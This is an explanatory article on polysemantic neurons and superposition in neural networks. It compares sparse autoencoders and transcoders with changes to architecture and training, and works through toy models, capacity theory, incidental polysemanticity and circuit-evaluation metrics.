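# Polysemantic neurons: sparse dictionaries compared with changing how the network is built and trained

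## Polysemantic neurons and the two kinds of remedy

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one thing. The difference matters in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts. Neurons are the obvious parts to start with, but many are polysemantic, so researchers can't simply describe them one at a time and then trace how they connect. Some researchers leave the network unchanged and train a second model, a sparse dictionary, to separate the mixture. Others change the network's design or training so that its neurons mix less. Some researchers have recently argued that the neurons of ordinary language models are readable enough without either remedy.

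### What an MLP neuron does

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. Attention layers carry information from one token's stream to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token separately and hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

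A neuron here means one hidden unit of an MLP layer. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and each neuron works in three steps:

1. It takes the inner product of the stream x with its own read vector k and adds a constant b, the bias. The result is large when the stream points along k.
2. It passes that number through a nonlinear function σ. The simplest choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The outcome, h = σ(k · x + b), is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" when h is well above zero.
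3. It multiplies its write vector v by h and adds the product to the stream.

The layer's output is the sum of h × v over all its neurons, plus a constant. For example, a ReLU neuron reading from a two-dimensional stream might have read vector (1, −1), bias −0.5 and write vector (0, 3). If the stream is (2, 1), the inner product is 1, the activation is 0.5, and the neuron adds (0, 1.5) to the stream. If the stream is (1, 2), the sum before the ReLU is −1.5, the activation is 0, and the neuron adds nothing.

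*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) gave an interpretation of this arithmetic that is still used, in which the read vector is a key that matches some pattern in the text and the write vector is the value stored under that key, such as a guess at which tokens tend to follow. Many newer models, including the Llama 3 family, have gated layers in which a second inner product scales the activation, but each neuron still has one activation and one write vector.

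Individual neurons are worth looking at because of the nonlinearity in step 2. The residual stream has no such step. If we rotate the stream, along with every vector that reads from it or writes to it, all the inner products stay the same and the model behaves exactly as before, but each coordinate of the stream now carries something different. So there is no reason to expect any one coordinate to mean something.

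The same rotation fails on the activations of an MLP layer. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so the axes matter. Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, therefore measure neurons immediately after the nonlinearity, where each is more likely to mean something by itself.

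The choice of where to measure therefore matters. The output of an MLP layer, after the write vectors have combined the activations, belongs to the stream and in theory has no privileged basis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier comparisons between neurons and dictionaries used those outputs to represent the neurons. However, a March 2023 note in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* discusses work that found trained models departing from the expectation that stream coordinates have no special significance.

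### Mixed neurons and overlapping features

A privileged basis encourages a network to represent one thing per neuron but does not force it to. In the best-known counterexample, described in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), unit 55 of layer 4e in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. (InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so the same unit scans every position of the image, but the point does not depend on this.) To check whether the unit was detecting something these share, such as a resemblance between headlights and eyes, the researchers used feature visualization, which adjusts an image until the unit fires as strongly as possible. The images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no subtle property common to all of them.

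Other models also have polysemantic neurons. *VITAL* (2025), a paper on feature visualization, shows units in the classifier ResNet50 that respond to both burritos and dog bodies, or to both mattresses and race cars. Gurnee and colleagues studied language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found early-layer neurons that fire on many unrelated phrases.

The problem gets worse when one traces the connections between neurons. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

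Calling a neuron polysemantic requires a way to count the things it responds to. The usual unit is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) settle on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and concede that this is slightly circular. Gurnee and colleagues add that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on whether one treats a combination of related properties as one feature or several.

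Researchers agree more about how networks store features, at least as a working assumption. They assume that each feature has a direction in activation space, and that the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by how strongly that feature is present. With this assumption, two small pictures are enough to distinguish polysemanticity from superposition, which the literature often conflates.

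For the first picture, suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, A and B. If A's direction is (1, 0) and B's is (0, 1), each neuron carries one feature. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees, to (1/√2, 1/√2) and (−1/√2, 1/√2). When A has strength a and B has strength b, the first neuron's value is (a − b)/√2 and the second's is (a + b)/√2. (A real ReLU layer cannot output negative values, so these values represent changes from a baseline.) Both neurons are now polysemantic, responding equally strongly to both features. But the directions are still at right angles, so both strengths can be recovered exactly. Adding the two values and dividing by √2 gives a, and subtracting the first from the second and dividing by √2 gives b.

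The second picture has the same two neurons but adds a third feature. The three feature directions are (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. At most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so some overlap is unavoidable, and here every pair has an inner product of −1/2. Representing more features than there are dimensions, using directions that are not orthogonal, is called superposition. The first neuron responds to all three features and the second to two of them, and no rotation can give each feature its own neuron.

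The overlap causes false readings. A feature's reading is the inner product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The last two are false readings, called interference. A ReLU removes them here because they are negative, and the recovery is exact, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), shows. If the first two features are both present with strength 1, each of their readings is only 1/2. If all three are present equally, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, the same as for an empty input, so no method can tell those two cases apart.

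A decoder can do better than the simple ReLU reading if it can assume that strengths are never negative and that at least one of the three features is absent. Any two explanations of the same activation vector in this picture differ by an equal amount of all three features, so only one explanation satisfies both assumptions, and the decoder can always recover the strengths exactly. Knowing that few features are present at once makes up for the missing dimension, and sparse dictionaries use the same idea. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so they can fit many more directions with overlaps far smaller than 1/2.

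Polysemanticity can occur without superposition, as the first picture shows, although Gurnee and colleagues describe it as a consequence of superposition. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions, not by the neurons. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature to a stated accuracy. The distinction affects the choice of remedy. If a layer's features are merely rotated relative to its neurons, finding the right rotation is enough, and a network trained to align its features with its neurons would have room for all of them. If the features outnumber the neurons, any readable description needs more units than the layer has, and a network of the same size with one feature per neuron has to drop some features.

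### Three strategies

In 2020, *Zoom In* raised the possibility of either "unfolding" a network to turn its polysemantic neurons into pure features or training networks without such neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* expanded these two options into three strategies.

The first remedy is to build networks without superposition by changing the architecture, the training procedure or the loss, which is the error that training minimises. Elhage, Hume and colleagues removed superposition from their small artificial networks just by adding a penalty on the total size of the hidden activations, but this raised the loss. They expected the increase to be large in serious language models if the number of neurons stays fixed, because so much of what such models represent is rare and can be packed tightly. They were less sure that the loss would still be higher if the amount of computation were fixed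 instead.

The second strategy leaves an ordinary trained network unchanged and finds which directions carry its features. It does this with a sparse dictionary, a large learned set of directions of which only a few are needed to rebuild any one activation vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a dictionary by reconstructing activations, while a transcoder learns one by predicting a layer's output from its input. The dictionary's units are called latents and are separate from the original network's neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes an example in the network with the cat-and-car unit. One early neuron looked thoroughly polysemantic, and an SAE split its behaviour among latents for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and more complex edge patterns.

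Training a sparse dictionary means recording a network's activations and fitting a separate model to them. The strategy's main attraction is that it leaves the network's weights unchanged and so cannot damage performance, but the neurons also stay as polysemantic as before. *Toy Models of Superposition* described several difficulties with this strategy before anyone had tried it on a large model. Nobody knows in advance how many features to look for. The latents are "virtual neurons" rather than the units the network computes with. The fitting problem is huge, on the order of millions of neurons by billions of tokens. And because the network has already been trained, its training can no longer be changed to discourage overlap between features.

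The third strategy combines the two by training a network that has less superposition, or a more convenient kind, and then decoding what remains with a dictionary.

### Measuring tools

Comparing these strategies takes some way to tell whether a unit matters to the network and whether a description of it is right.

Ablation tests the first by switching a unit off and measuring what the network loses. Zero ablation sets the unit's activation to 0. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found this noisy, perhaps because 0 is an arbitrary value and later parts of the network may rely on the unit's usual level. They used mean ablation, which fixes the unit at its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across that set and keeps whatever is constant. Their reference sentences contained random names, so an ablated component could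 still indicate that a name was present, but not which one. Resampling replaces the unit's value with its value on another input.

A circuit is a small set of connected units that accounts for one behaviour. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, the units of attention layers. Circuits can also consist mostly of neurons. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reduces subject–verb agreement in the model pythia-1b to 18 neurons and one attention head.

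Two numbers grade a circuit. Let m be a measure of the behaviour, such as how far the network scores "Mary" above "John". Arora and colleagues define:

- faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the whole network − m with nothing)
- completeness = (m with the circuit ablated − m with nothing) / (m with the whole network − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means with every unit ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it can do the task alone, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model can't do the task without it. Lower completeness is therefore better, despite the name. Faithfulness should be close to 1 rather than as high as possible. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 189 attention heads scored +0.89 alone, while the intact model scored +0.55, presumably because parts outside the set lowered the intact model's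 score.

Both numbers are necessary because networks contain redundant components. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which can produce the behaviour alone. One circuit by itself is perfectly faithful, but ablating it changes nothing because the other takes over. Something similar happened in GPT-2 small when the researchers ablated all the heads that copy the correct name to the output. The score fell by only 5% because backup heads took on the role.

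Their test of completeness is stricter than Arora and colleagues', because the circuit and the full network must stay alike no matter which part of the circuit is removed from both. Their circuit was faithful, scoring within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, but a deliberate search found removals that made the two differ by as much as 3.09. They also required minimality, meaning that every member of the circuit makes a difference. The pythia-1b circuit has a similar limitation, since its discoverers say it is not the model's complete agreement mechanism.

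To compute the automated interpretability score, one language model is given passages on which a unit fires and writes a short description of what they have in common. A model given only this description then predicts how strongly the unit will fire on new passages, and the score is how well the predictions match the unit's actual activations, often measured as a correlation. The description "cat faces" would predict the InceptionV1 unit's activations poorly whenever a car appeared. But a low score may also result from a poor description. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts a neuron's activations into separate clusters of meaning, describes each, and revises the descriptions against the neuron's actual behaviour. It reports markedly higher correlations than methods that write one description in a single pass. The score also doesn't measure whether the network uses the unit. Shi and colleagues stress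 that testing this requires intervening on the unit and measuring what changes in the output.

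## Why a neuron comes to respond to unrelated things

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why training produces mixed neurons, and each suggests a different remedy. The best known is that a layer has fewer neurons than the network has features to represent, in which case a wider layer should help. But random starting weights can also tie features together by accident, even in a layer with enough neurons, which suggests changing how training runs. Since October 2026 researchers have also been debating whether the meanings in a mixed neuron are really unrelated, or whether neurons start with one meaning and extend to neighbouring ones. In that case, describing the neurons better may be more useful than trying to fix them. These causes can also act together.

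### Too little room

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tested the shortage explanation on networks small enough to inspect completely. The input x is a list of n artificial features. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector h = Wx with m dimensions, and then tries to rebuild it:

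x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that the network gives to feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes the inner product of h with every direction, which gives each feature's reading. The bias b and the ReLU then remove some of the interference. Training minimises the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, meaning how much an error on it costs. In an image classifier that has to tell dog breeds apart, for example, floppy ears would have high importance.

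A network with two dimensions and five features of varying importance represents more of the features as they become sparser. When the features are dense, it gives the two most important a dimension each and leaves out the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represents four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in exactly opposite directions, and leaves out only the least important. At 90% sparsity, it represents all five, with directions that point to the corners of a pentagon. Without the final ReLU, the same network represents only the two most important features, however sparse they are.

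The loss of that linear version shows why. It is roughly the sum of two terms:

- feature benefit: Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)²
- interference: the sum over i ≠ j of Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first term falls as a feature's direction approaches length 1. The second rises whenever two directions overlap, and in the linear network the benefit of representing an extra feature never outweighs the interference it causes. With a ReLU, if only feature i is present, with strength 1, its interference with feature j becomes Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)². Negative overlaps then add nothing to the loss, and a slightly negative bias cancels the effect of small positive overlaps as well. Most of the remaining loss comes from inputs in which several features are present, and these become rare as the features become sparser.

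Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, with two features and one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. If the network stores only the first feature and always reads the second as absent, its expected squared error is p. If it stores both with opposite signs, it reads them correctly unless both are present, in which case they cancel and it gets both wrong. The expected error is then 2p², so sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.01, sharing cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

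That threshold also depends on the features' relative importance. Suppose an error on the second feature counts only a tenth as much as an error on the first. Leaving the second out now gives an expected loss of 0.1p and sharing gives 1.1p², so sharing is better only when p is below 1/11. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size with many combinations of sparsity and importance. Each network either left the second feature out, represented both features in the one dimension, or gave the second the whole dimension, with sharp boundaries between the three outcomes.

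Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain such boundaries by treating room as a budget. They define the capacity of feature i as the fraction of a dimension that it occupies:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension it gets, and a feature that overlaps with no others has a capacity of 1. Each feature in an antipodal pair has a capacity of 1/2, each of three arranged in an equilateral triangle has 2/3, and each of five in a regular pentagon has 2/5. The capacities of all the features can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. When the loss is at its lowest, a little more capacity would reduce it by the same amount for every feature with a fractional capacity. A feature gets a whole dimension if extra capacity would reduce the loss by more than that amount all the way up to 1, and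 it gets none if even the first bit of capacity would reduce the loss by less.

Whether any feature gets only a fraction of a dimension depends on how much each additional part of the dimension lowers the loss. With diminishing returns, the first part lowers the loss most, so the loss is lower when the dimensions are divided among many features, which then overlap. With increasing returns, the last part lowers the loss most, so one fully represented feature is better than two half-represented ones, and superposition does not occur.

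The researchers analysed a network that has fewer neurons than features and whose neurons square their inputs. Its task is to compute Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where xᵢ is the value of feature i and vᵢ is its importance. Whether features share the network's capacity depends on their kurtosis, k. For a feature scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, k is the average of x⁴, which is large when the feature is usually near zero but occasionally far from it. If k is 3 or less, the most important features take up all the capacity. If k is above 3, features share capacity when their importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where λ is a cut-off that depends on how much capacity the network has.

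A feature that is present with probability p, and whose value is then spread evenly around zero, has k = 1.8/p. Sharing becomes possible once the feature is absent more than 40% of the time. At p = 0.1, k is 18 and features can share a neuron even if their importance differs by a factor of up to 8.5. At p = 0.01, the limit is about 90. Since most properties of text or images are absent most of the time, the shortage account predicts much sharing in any layer that has too few neurons.

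It is less clear how far this carries over to the MLP neurons of a transformer. The vector h in the first toy model has no nonlinearity, so its axes are arbitrary and the model resembles the residual stream more than an MLP layer. The squaring model of Scherlis and colleagues is closer to an MLP layer, because its nonlinear neurons have to compute something. Its shared features form one large group and spread across many neurons under any rotation, whereas features in the first toy model often form small separate groups, and a suitable rotation would leave only a few on each axis. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that the choice of architecture might therefore control how badly neurons mix features.

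Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical well-trained transformer has something like superposition in its residual stream but not in its neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. Another is that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. This fits the usual layout, in which the stream is narrower than an MLP layer but carries the output of every layer. She also cites VPD, a method for splitting a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in MLP layers than there are neurons. This is evidence against a shortage of neurons only if VPD finds nearly everything the layer does.

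Theory allows features to share neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, m dimensions can store exponentially many sparse on-or-off features. Computing new features is harder. For certain families of tasks, such as finding which pairs of features occur together, a network with layers of width m can produce at most about m²/log m outputs. That limit is still far more than m, and researchers have constructed networks that come close to it. A small trained network also learned to share neurons when it had to output the absolute value of each feature, a task that would otherwise take two ReLU neurons per feature. So neurons can compute in superposition, but how much they do so in large transformers is an open question.

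### Accidents of training

A layer with at least as many neurons as features could have a separate neuron for each feature. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that training can still put several features on one neuron, which the paper calls incidental polysemanticity. A preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes the mechanism in detail.

The network again learns to reproduce its own input. It has n features, m hidden units with m at least as large as n, a ReLU on the output and no biases. Each training input contains exactly one feature, with strength 1. The loss also includes an L1 penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations. Since only one feature is present at a time, those activations are just that feature's weights, and the loss for feature i is

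(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁

where ‖Wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The first two terms are feature benefit and interference again. The third leads to a contest that one hidden unit wins:

1. The weights start as random numbers, so each feature happens to have one unit to which it connects most strongly.
2. Feature benefit pushes each weight up in proportion to its size, while the penalty pushes every weight down by the same amount. Weights above a threshold grow and the others shrink towards zero.
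3. The threshold rises as the smaller weights disappear, until a single unit represents the feature.

Two features collide if they start with their largest weights on the same unit. With n features and m units, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features and each pair collides with probability 1/m, so there should be about n²/(2m) collisions.

If the two weights have the same sign, interference shrinks both, and the unit soon stops representing at least one of the features. If they have opposite signs, the inner product is negative and the ReLU removes it, so the features can keep sharing the unit. The unit then represents one feature with positive activations and the other with negative ones. Half of all collisions involve opposite signs, so training should produce about n²/(4m) polysemantic units.

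The researchers trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 hidden units, and the results followed this formula. It gives 64 polysemantic units in the narrowest network, a quarter of the layer, and 4 in the widest, which has sixteen units for every feature. The expected number falls below one only when the layer has more than 16,384 units, so eliminating accidental mixing by widening the network requires far more units than features.

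The result depends on some artificial conditions. Two features never appear together in training, so they can share a unit without interfering with each other. If two features on a shared unit did appear together with equal strength, they would cancel and the network would lose both. A reader of the preliminary report predicted that polysemanticity would drop sharply, perhaps to zero, if features co-occurred often enough. The researchers agreed that the assumption matters but thought it fairly realistic, because most unrelated features rarely occur together.

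The harmless collisions also require negative activations, which a ReLU neuron cannot produce. The researchers suggest that two features could also share a neuron harmlessly if they never occur in the same context, because the context would show which one is present.

Few practitioners use an L1 penalty on activations, but Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can also trigger incidental polysemanticity. Shi and colleagues note that Lecomte's team also observed incidental polysemanticity in trained models, although the team established the mechanism in simplified settings.

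Because this kind of mixing depends on the starting weights and the course of training, a small change to the network might undo it. The preliminary report suggests duplicating a mixed neuron, halving the output weights of both copies so that the layer's output stays the same, adding a little noise to their input weights, and then training for a few more steps. The copies might diverge until each represents one of the two features. The report does not test this idea, and it leaves open whether anyone can tell accidental mixing from mixing caused by a shortage of room by looking only at the trained network.

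### Growth into neighbouring territory

Both explanations assume that the features on a neuron are unrelated. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made the cat-and-car unit famous. He now thinks that he and his colleagues misread their main examples, and that most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization. He labels the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

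In recursive generalization, a neuron first detects one thing, then comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic, but each step follows from the one before. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press account of the essay, describes a visual neuron that starts by responding to rapeseed flowers. It comes to respond to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

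The essay's most direct challenge to superposition concerns a circuit in InceptionV1, which *Zoom In* had used to introduce the idea. Olah and colleagues had found a car feature that seemed to spread across a set of dog-detecting neurons in the next layer. They interpreted this as the network storing the car as a particular pattern across the dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

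Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the pattern, and a stored feature is useful only if something retrieves it. According to 高, Cammarata's team traced the circuit with gradients and ablations and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the viewer. A car seen from the front is one such object, so the car signal passes through these neurons to the parts of the network that classify cars and dogs. The neurons had looked like dog detectors because InceptionV1's training data contains far more dogs than cars, so feature visualization tended to produce dogs.

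The same account reinterprets the cat-and-car unit. The team adjusted feature visualization to stay closer to the way real images activate the unit, and looked for the images that suppress it most. They concluded that the unit detects V shapes, including the pointed faces of foxes, flames, the fronts of cars and the spray from a fireboat, and that round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The V shape could plausibly be the shared property that Olah and colleagues failed to find, though it is harder to see in the furry legs that also activated the unit.

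If both reinterpretations are right, they remove two well-known examples of superposition but don't show that it is rare elsewhere. Cammarata says the car-and-dog circuit is the only one of its kind he has seen, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second. He also retrained the original InceptionV1 and tracked the least readable neurons he could find, which turned out to be growing to cover adjacent features. He blames the rest of the confusion on weak visualization tools and design faults that made the later layers "overflow".

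Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). One difficulty is that a patient observer can connect almost any two things, including flowers and broccoli, by a chain of small steps. Watching a neuron during training gives better evidence than a story made up afterwards, because it shows whether the intermediate stages appear in the right order. A blind comparison would be stronger still. If people can tell the set of things a neuron responds to from a random set without being told which is which, the neuron's grouping has some meaning.

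The toy models can't settle the matter because their features are usually independent, so anything a neuron mixes is unrelated by construction. Shi and colleagues note that when researchers train toy models on correlated features, the feature directions can form clusters and cycles. A shortage of room could therefore produce meaningful groupings in real networks too. The accounts differ most over what happens when room runs out. Cammarata expects one neuron to cover many kinds of car, while under the shortage account a neuron could also combine cars with something unrelated that rarely appears with them.

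In language models, the seemingly unrelated inputs that activate a neuron can simply share a word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies this as a confound in measures of polysemanticity. A neuron that fires on "bank" in passages about rivers and about money would seem to respond to two concepts, but it may only be detecting the word.

### What each cause predicts

The training loss may also directly encourage neurons to mix features. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, can favour a neuron that gives partial information about several features over one that gives full information about a single feature, even in a network with only one neuron. In the toy models, by contrast, sharing helps because several units or a ReLU can remove most of the interference between features.

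Widening a layer can help to separate these causes, but a small increase may not be enough to tell them apart. In a toy model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features the model learned. A wider layer can therefore stay just as mixed until there are no more useful features to learn. If the mixing is accidental, the number of mixed neurons should instead halve each time the width doubles.

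Retraining a network with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights, is a good way to test whether features share a neuron by accident. In the incidental model, the chance that a given pair of features harmlessly shares a unit is only 1/(2m), where m is the number of units, or about one in 8,000 for 4,096 units. If the same unrelated pair kept sharing a neuron across many seeds, chance would be a poor explanation.

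If features come to share a neuron mainly by accident, penalizing activations to make them sparse could increase the mixing, because in that model the penalty keeps the features together. If they share neurons because the network has too few for all its features, the same penalty should reduce mixing but make the network drop features.

A dictionary with more entries than the layer has neurons should find more distinct features than neurons only if the layer holds that many. If the growth account is right, the dictionary should mostly return the neurons themselves or finer divisions of them. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises Cammarata's essay as finding that SAEs mostly produced copies of existing neurons.

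The table lists these predictions. Some come from the toy models or Cammarata's essay, and the others are inferences from how each cause is supposed to work.

| Cause | Widen the layer | Force activation sparsity | Change the random seed | Fit a dictionary larger than the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of room | New features fill the space first; mixing ends once there are about as many neurons as useful features | Less mixing, but the network drops features and its loss rises | Different groupings, with a similar amount of mixing | More distinct features than neurons, if few are active at once |
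| Accident | Mixing falls in proportion to 1/m and disappears only at very large widths | No cure, and possibly more mixing | Different pairs share neurons; a given pair rarely recurs | Separates the pairs, but finds no more features than neurons |
| Growth into neighbouring territory | Broad neurons divide into more specific ones | Fewer weak offshoots, with the main meaning unchanged | Different offshoots, but the groupings still make sense | Mostly copies of neurons, or finer divisions of them |
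| Pressure from the training loss | Little help until there are enough neurons for the useful features | Mixing remains, even with one active neuron per input | A similar amount of mixing, because mixing lowers the loss | Cannot separate features that produce identical activations |

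## How a sparse dictionary separates mixed features

Researchers can test these explanations by fitting a dictionary larger than the layer. They also use this method to try to separate mixed features without changing the network. The idea is older than language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* to neuroscientists who proposed that the brain represents information with a few active signals at a time, and to engineers who described a signal as the sum of a few entries from a large list.

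### Why sparsity makes recovery possible

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, approximate each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

The dictionary is the set of directions dᵢ, each a vector of length 1. The activation of latent i is fᵢ, which is zero or positive. The directions and the vector b are the same for every input, so only the activations change.

The right directions alone are not enough to determine the activations. A layer with 512 neurons gives 512 equations, but a dictionary with 4,096 latents has 4,096 unknown activations, so many different combinations of activations could produce the same vector.

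Now suppose that at most ten latents are active at once. If two different sets of ten produced the same vector, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 20 directions that adds up to zero. In a space with 512 dimensions, 20 directions almost never cancel exactly, so only one set fits. (The argument is weaker if the dictionary contains near-duplicates, because two sets can then fit almost equally well.)

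Finding that set is hard. There are more than 10²⁹ ways to choose ten latents from 4,096, and the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Dictionary-learning methods usually solve an easier version of the problem or pick latents one at a time, and most repeat the search for every vector. Bricken and colleagues tried several of these methods but chose a weaker one, the sparse autoencoder, which computes all the activations in a single step.

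One reason was compute, since they wanted to train on billions of vectors. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network can't access. The network doesn't solve an NP-hard problem each time it uses its activations. An SAE has almost the same structure as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the network at picking out features. This argument relies on resemblance, though, and a large model can process the same information over many layers, so it might recover features that a single step misses.

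### Three features in a plane

The part of the SAE that computes the activations is the encoder:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

Each latent works like a ReLU neuron that reads from x − b, using a row of Wₑ as its read vector. The decoder multiplies each direction dᵢ by fᵢ and adds the results to b to get the reconstruction x̂.

The earlier triangle of three directions, where each pair has an inner product of −1/2, shows what this encoder can recover. Suppose an SAE has learned exactly these directions, uses them for both encoding and decoding, and has zero biases.

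| Features present, each with strength 1 | Readings before the ReLU | Activations of the three latents | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 | Exact |
| First and second | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Right direction, half the length |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Exact, because x is zero |

With two features, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) identifies the right pair but measures each at half its true strength. With three, it identifies none of them, although its reconstruction error is still zero.

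*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three features have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) outputs 0.3 for the first and zero for the other two. Part of this loss is unavoidable. Equal amounts of the three features cancel, so strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 produce the same vector as 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Interference then reduces the 0.4 to 0.3 and the 0.2 to zero, and a better method could avoid this second loss.

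An exact search for the sparsest explanation would recover 0.4 and 0.2. If x has coordinates (x₁, x₂) and at most two features are present, the strength of the first feature is x₁ + |x₂|/√3 when that is positive, and zero otherwise. A latent can't reproduce the absolute value because it only computes one weighted sum and applies a ReLU, so no choice of weights would let this encoder recover the strengths in every pair correctly.

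The example also shows a reason to use a weak method. A neuron in the network that takes its input along the first direction has the same limitation as the SAE, so it also receives 1/2 when the first two features are present. The SAE's reading therefore matches what that neuron receives, even though it gets the feature's strength wrong.

How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three is present independently with probability 0.3, about a third of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. With a probability of 0.01, only about 1% do. Cui and colleagues prove that as features become extremely sparse, an SAE's best solution recovers all of them exactly. They leave out biases and the sparsity penalty, and assume that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. Feature directions in real layers overlap less than in this triangle,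 but many more features may be active at once.

### Training the dictionary

The example assumed that the SAE already had the right directions. In practice it has to learn them along with the encoder, by minimising

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the latents' activations, and the constant λ sets its strength.

Minimizing reconstruction error alone wouldn't separate the features. The activations of a ReLU layer are never negative, so a dictionary could rebuild them perfectly by copying each neuron with its own latent. The penalty on the sum of the latents' activations makes it better to use one latent for a whole feature. Suppose a feature activates four neurons by 1/2 each. Four latents that copy those neurons have activations that add up to 2, while a single latent that points along the feature's direction can produce the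 same vector with an activation of 1, which halves the penalty.

The penalty adds up activations instead of counting active latents because a count doesn't change when an activation changes slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. The directions must also have a fixed length. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, the SAE could reduce the penalty by making every activation smaller and every direction longer, without making the activations any sparser.

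The L1 penalty also makes latent activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. If a latent's direction is exactly right and the feature has strength 1, an activation of f gives a loss of (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest when f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1.

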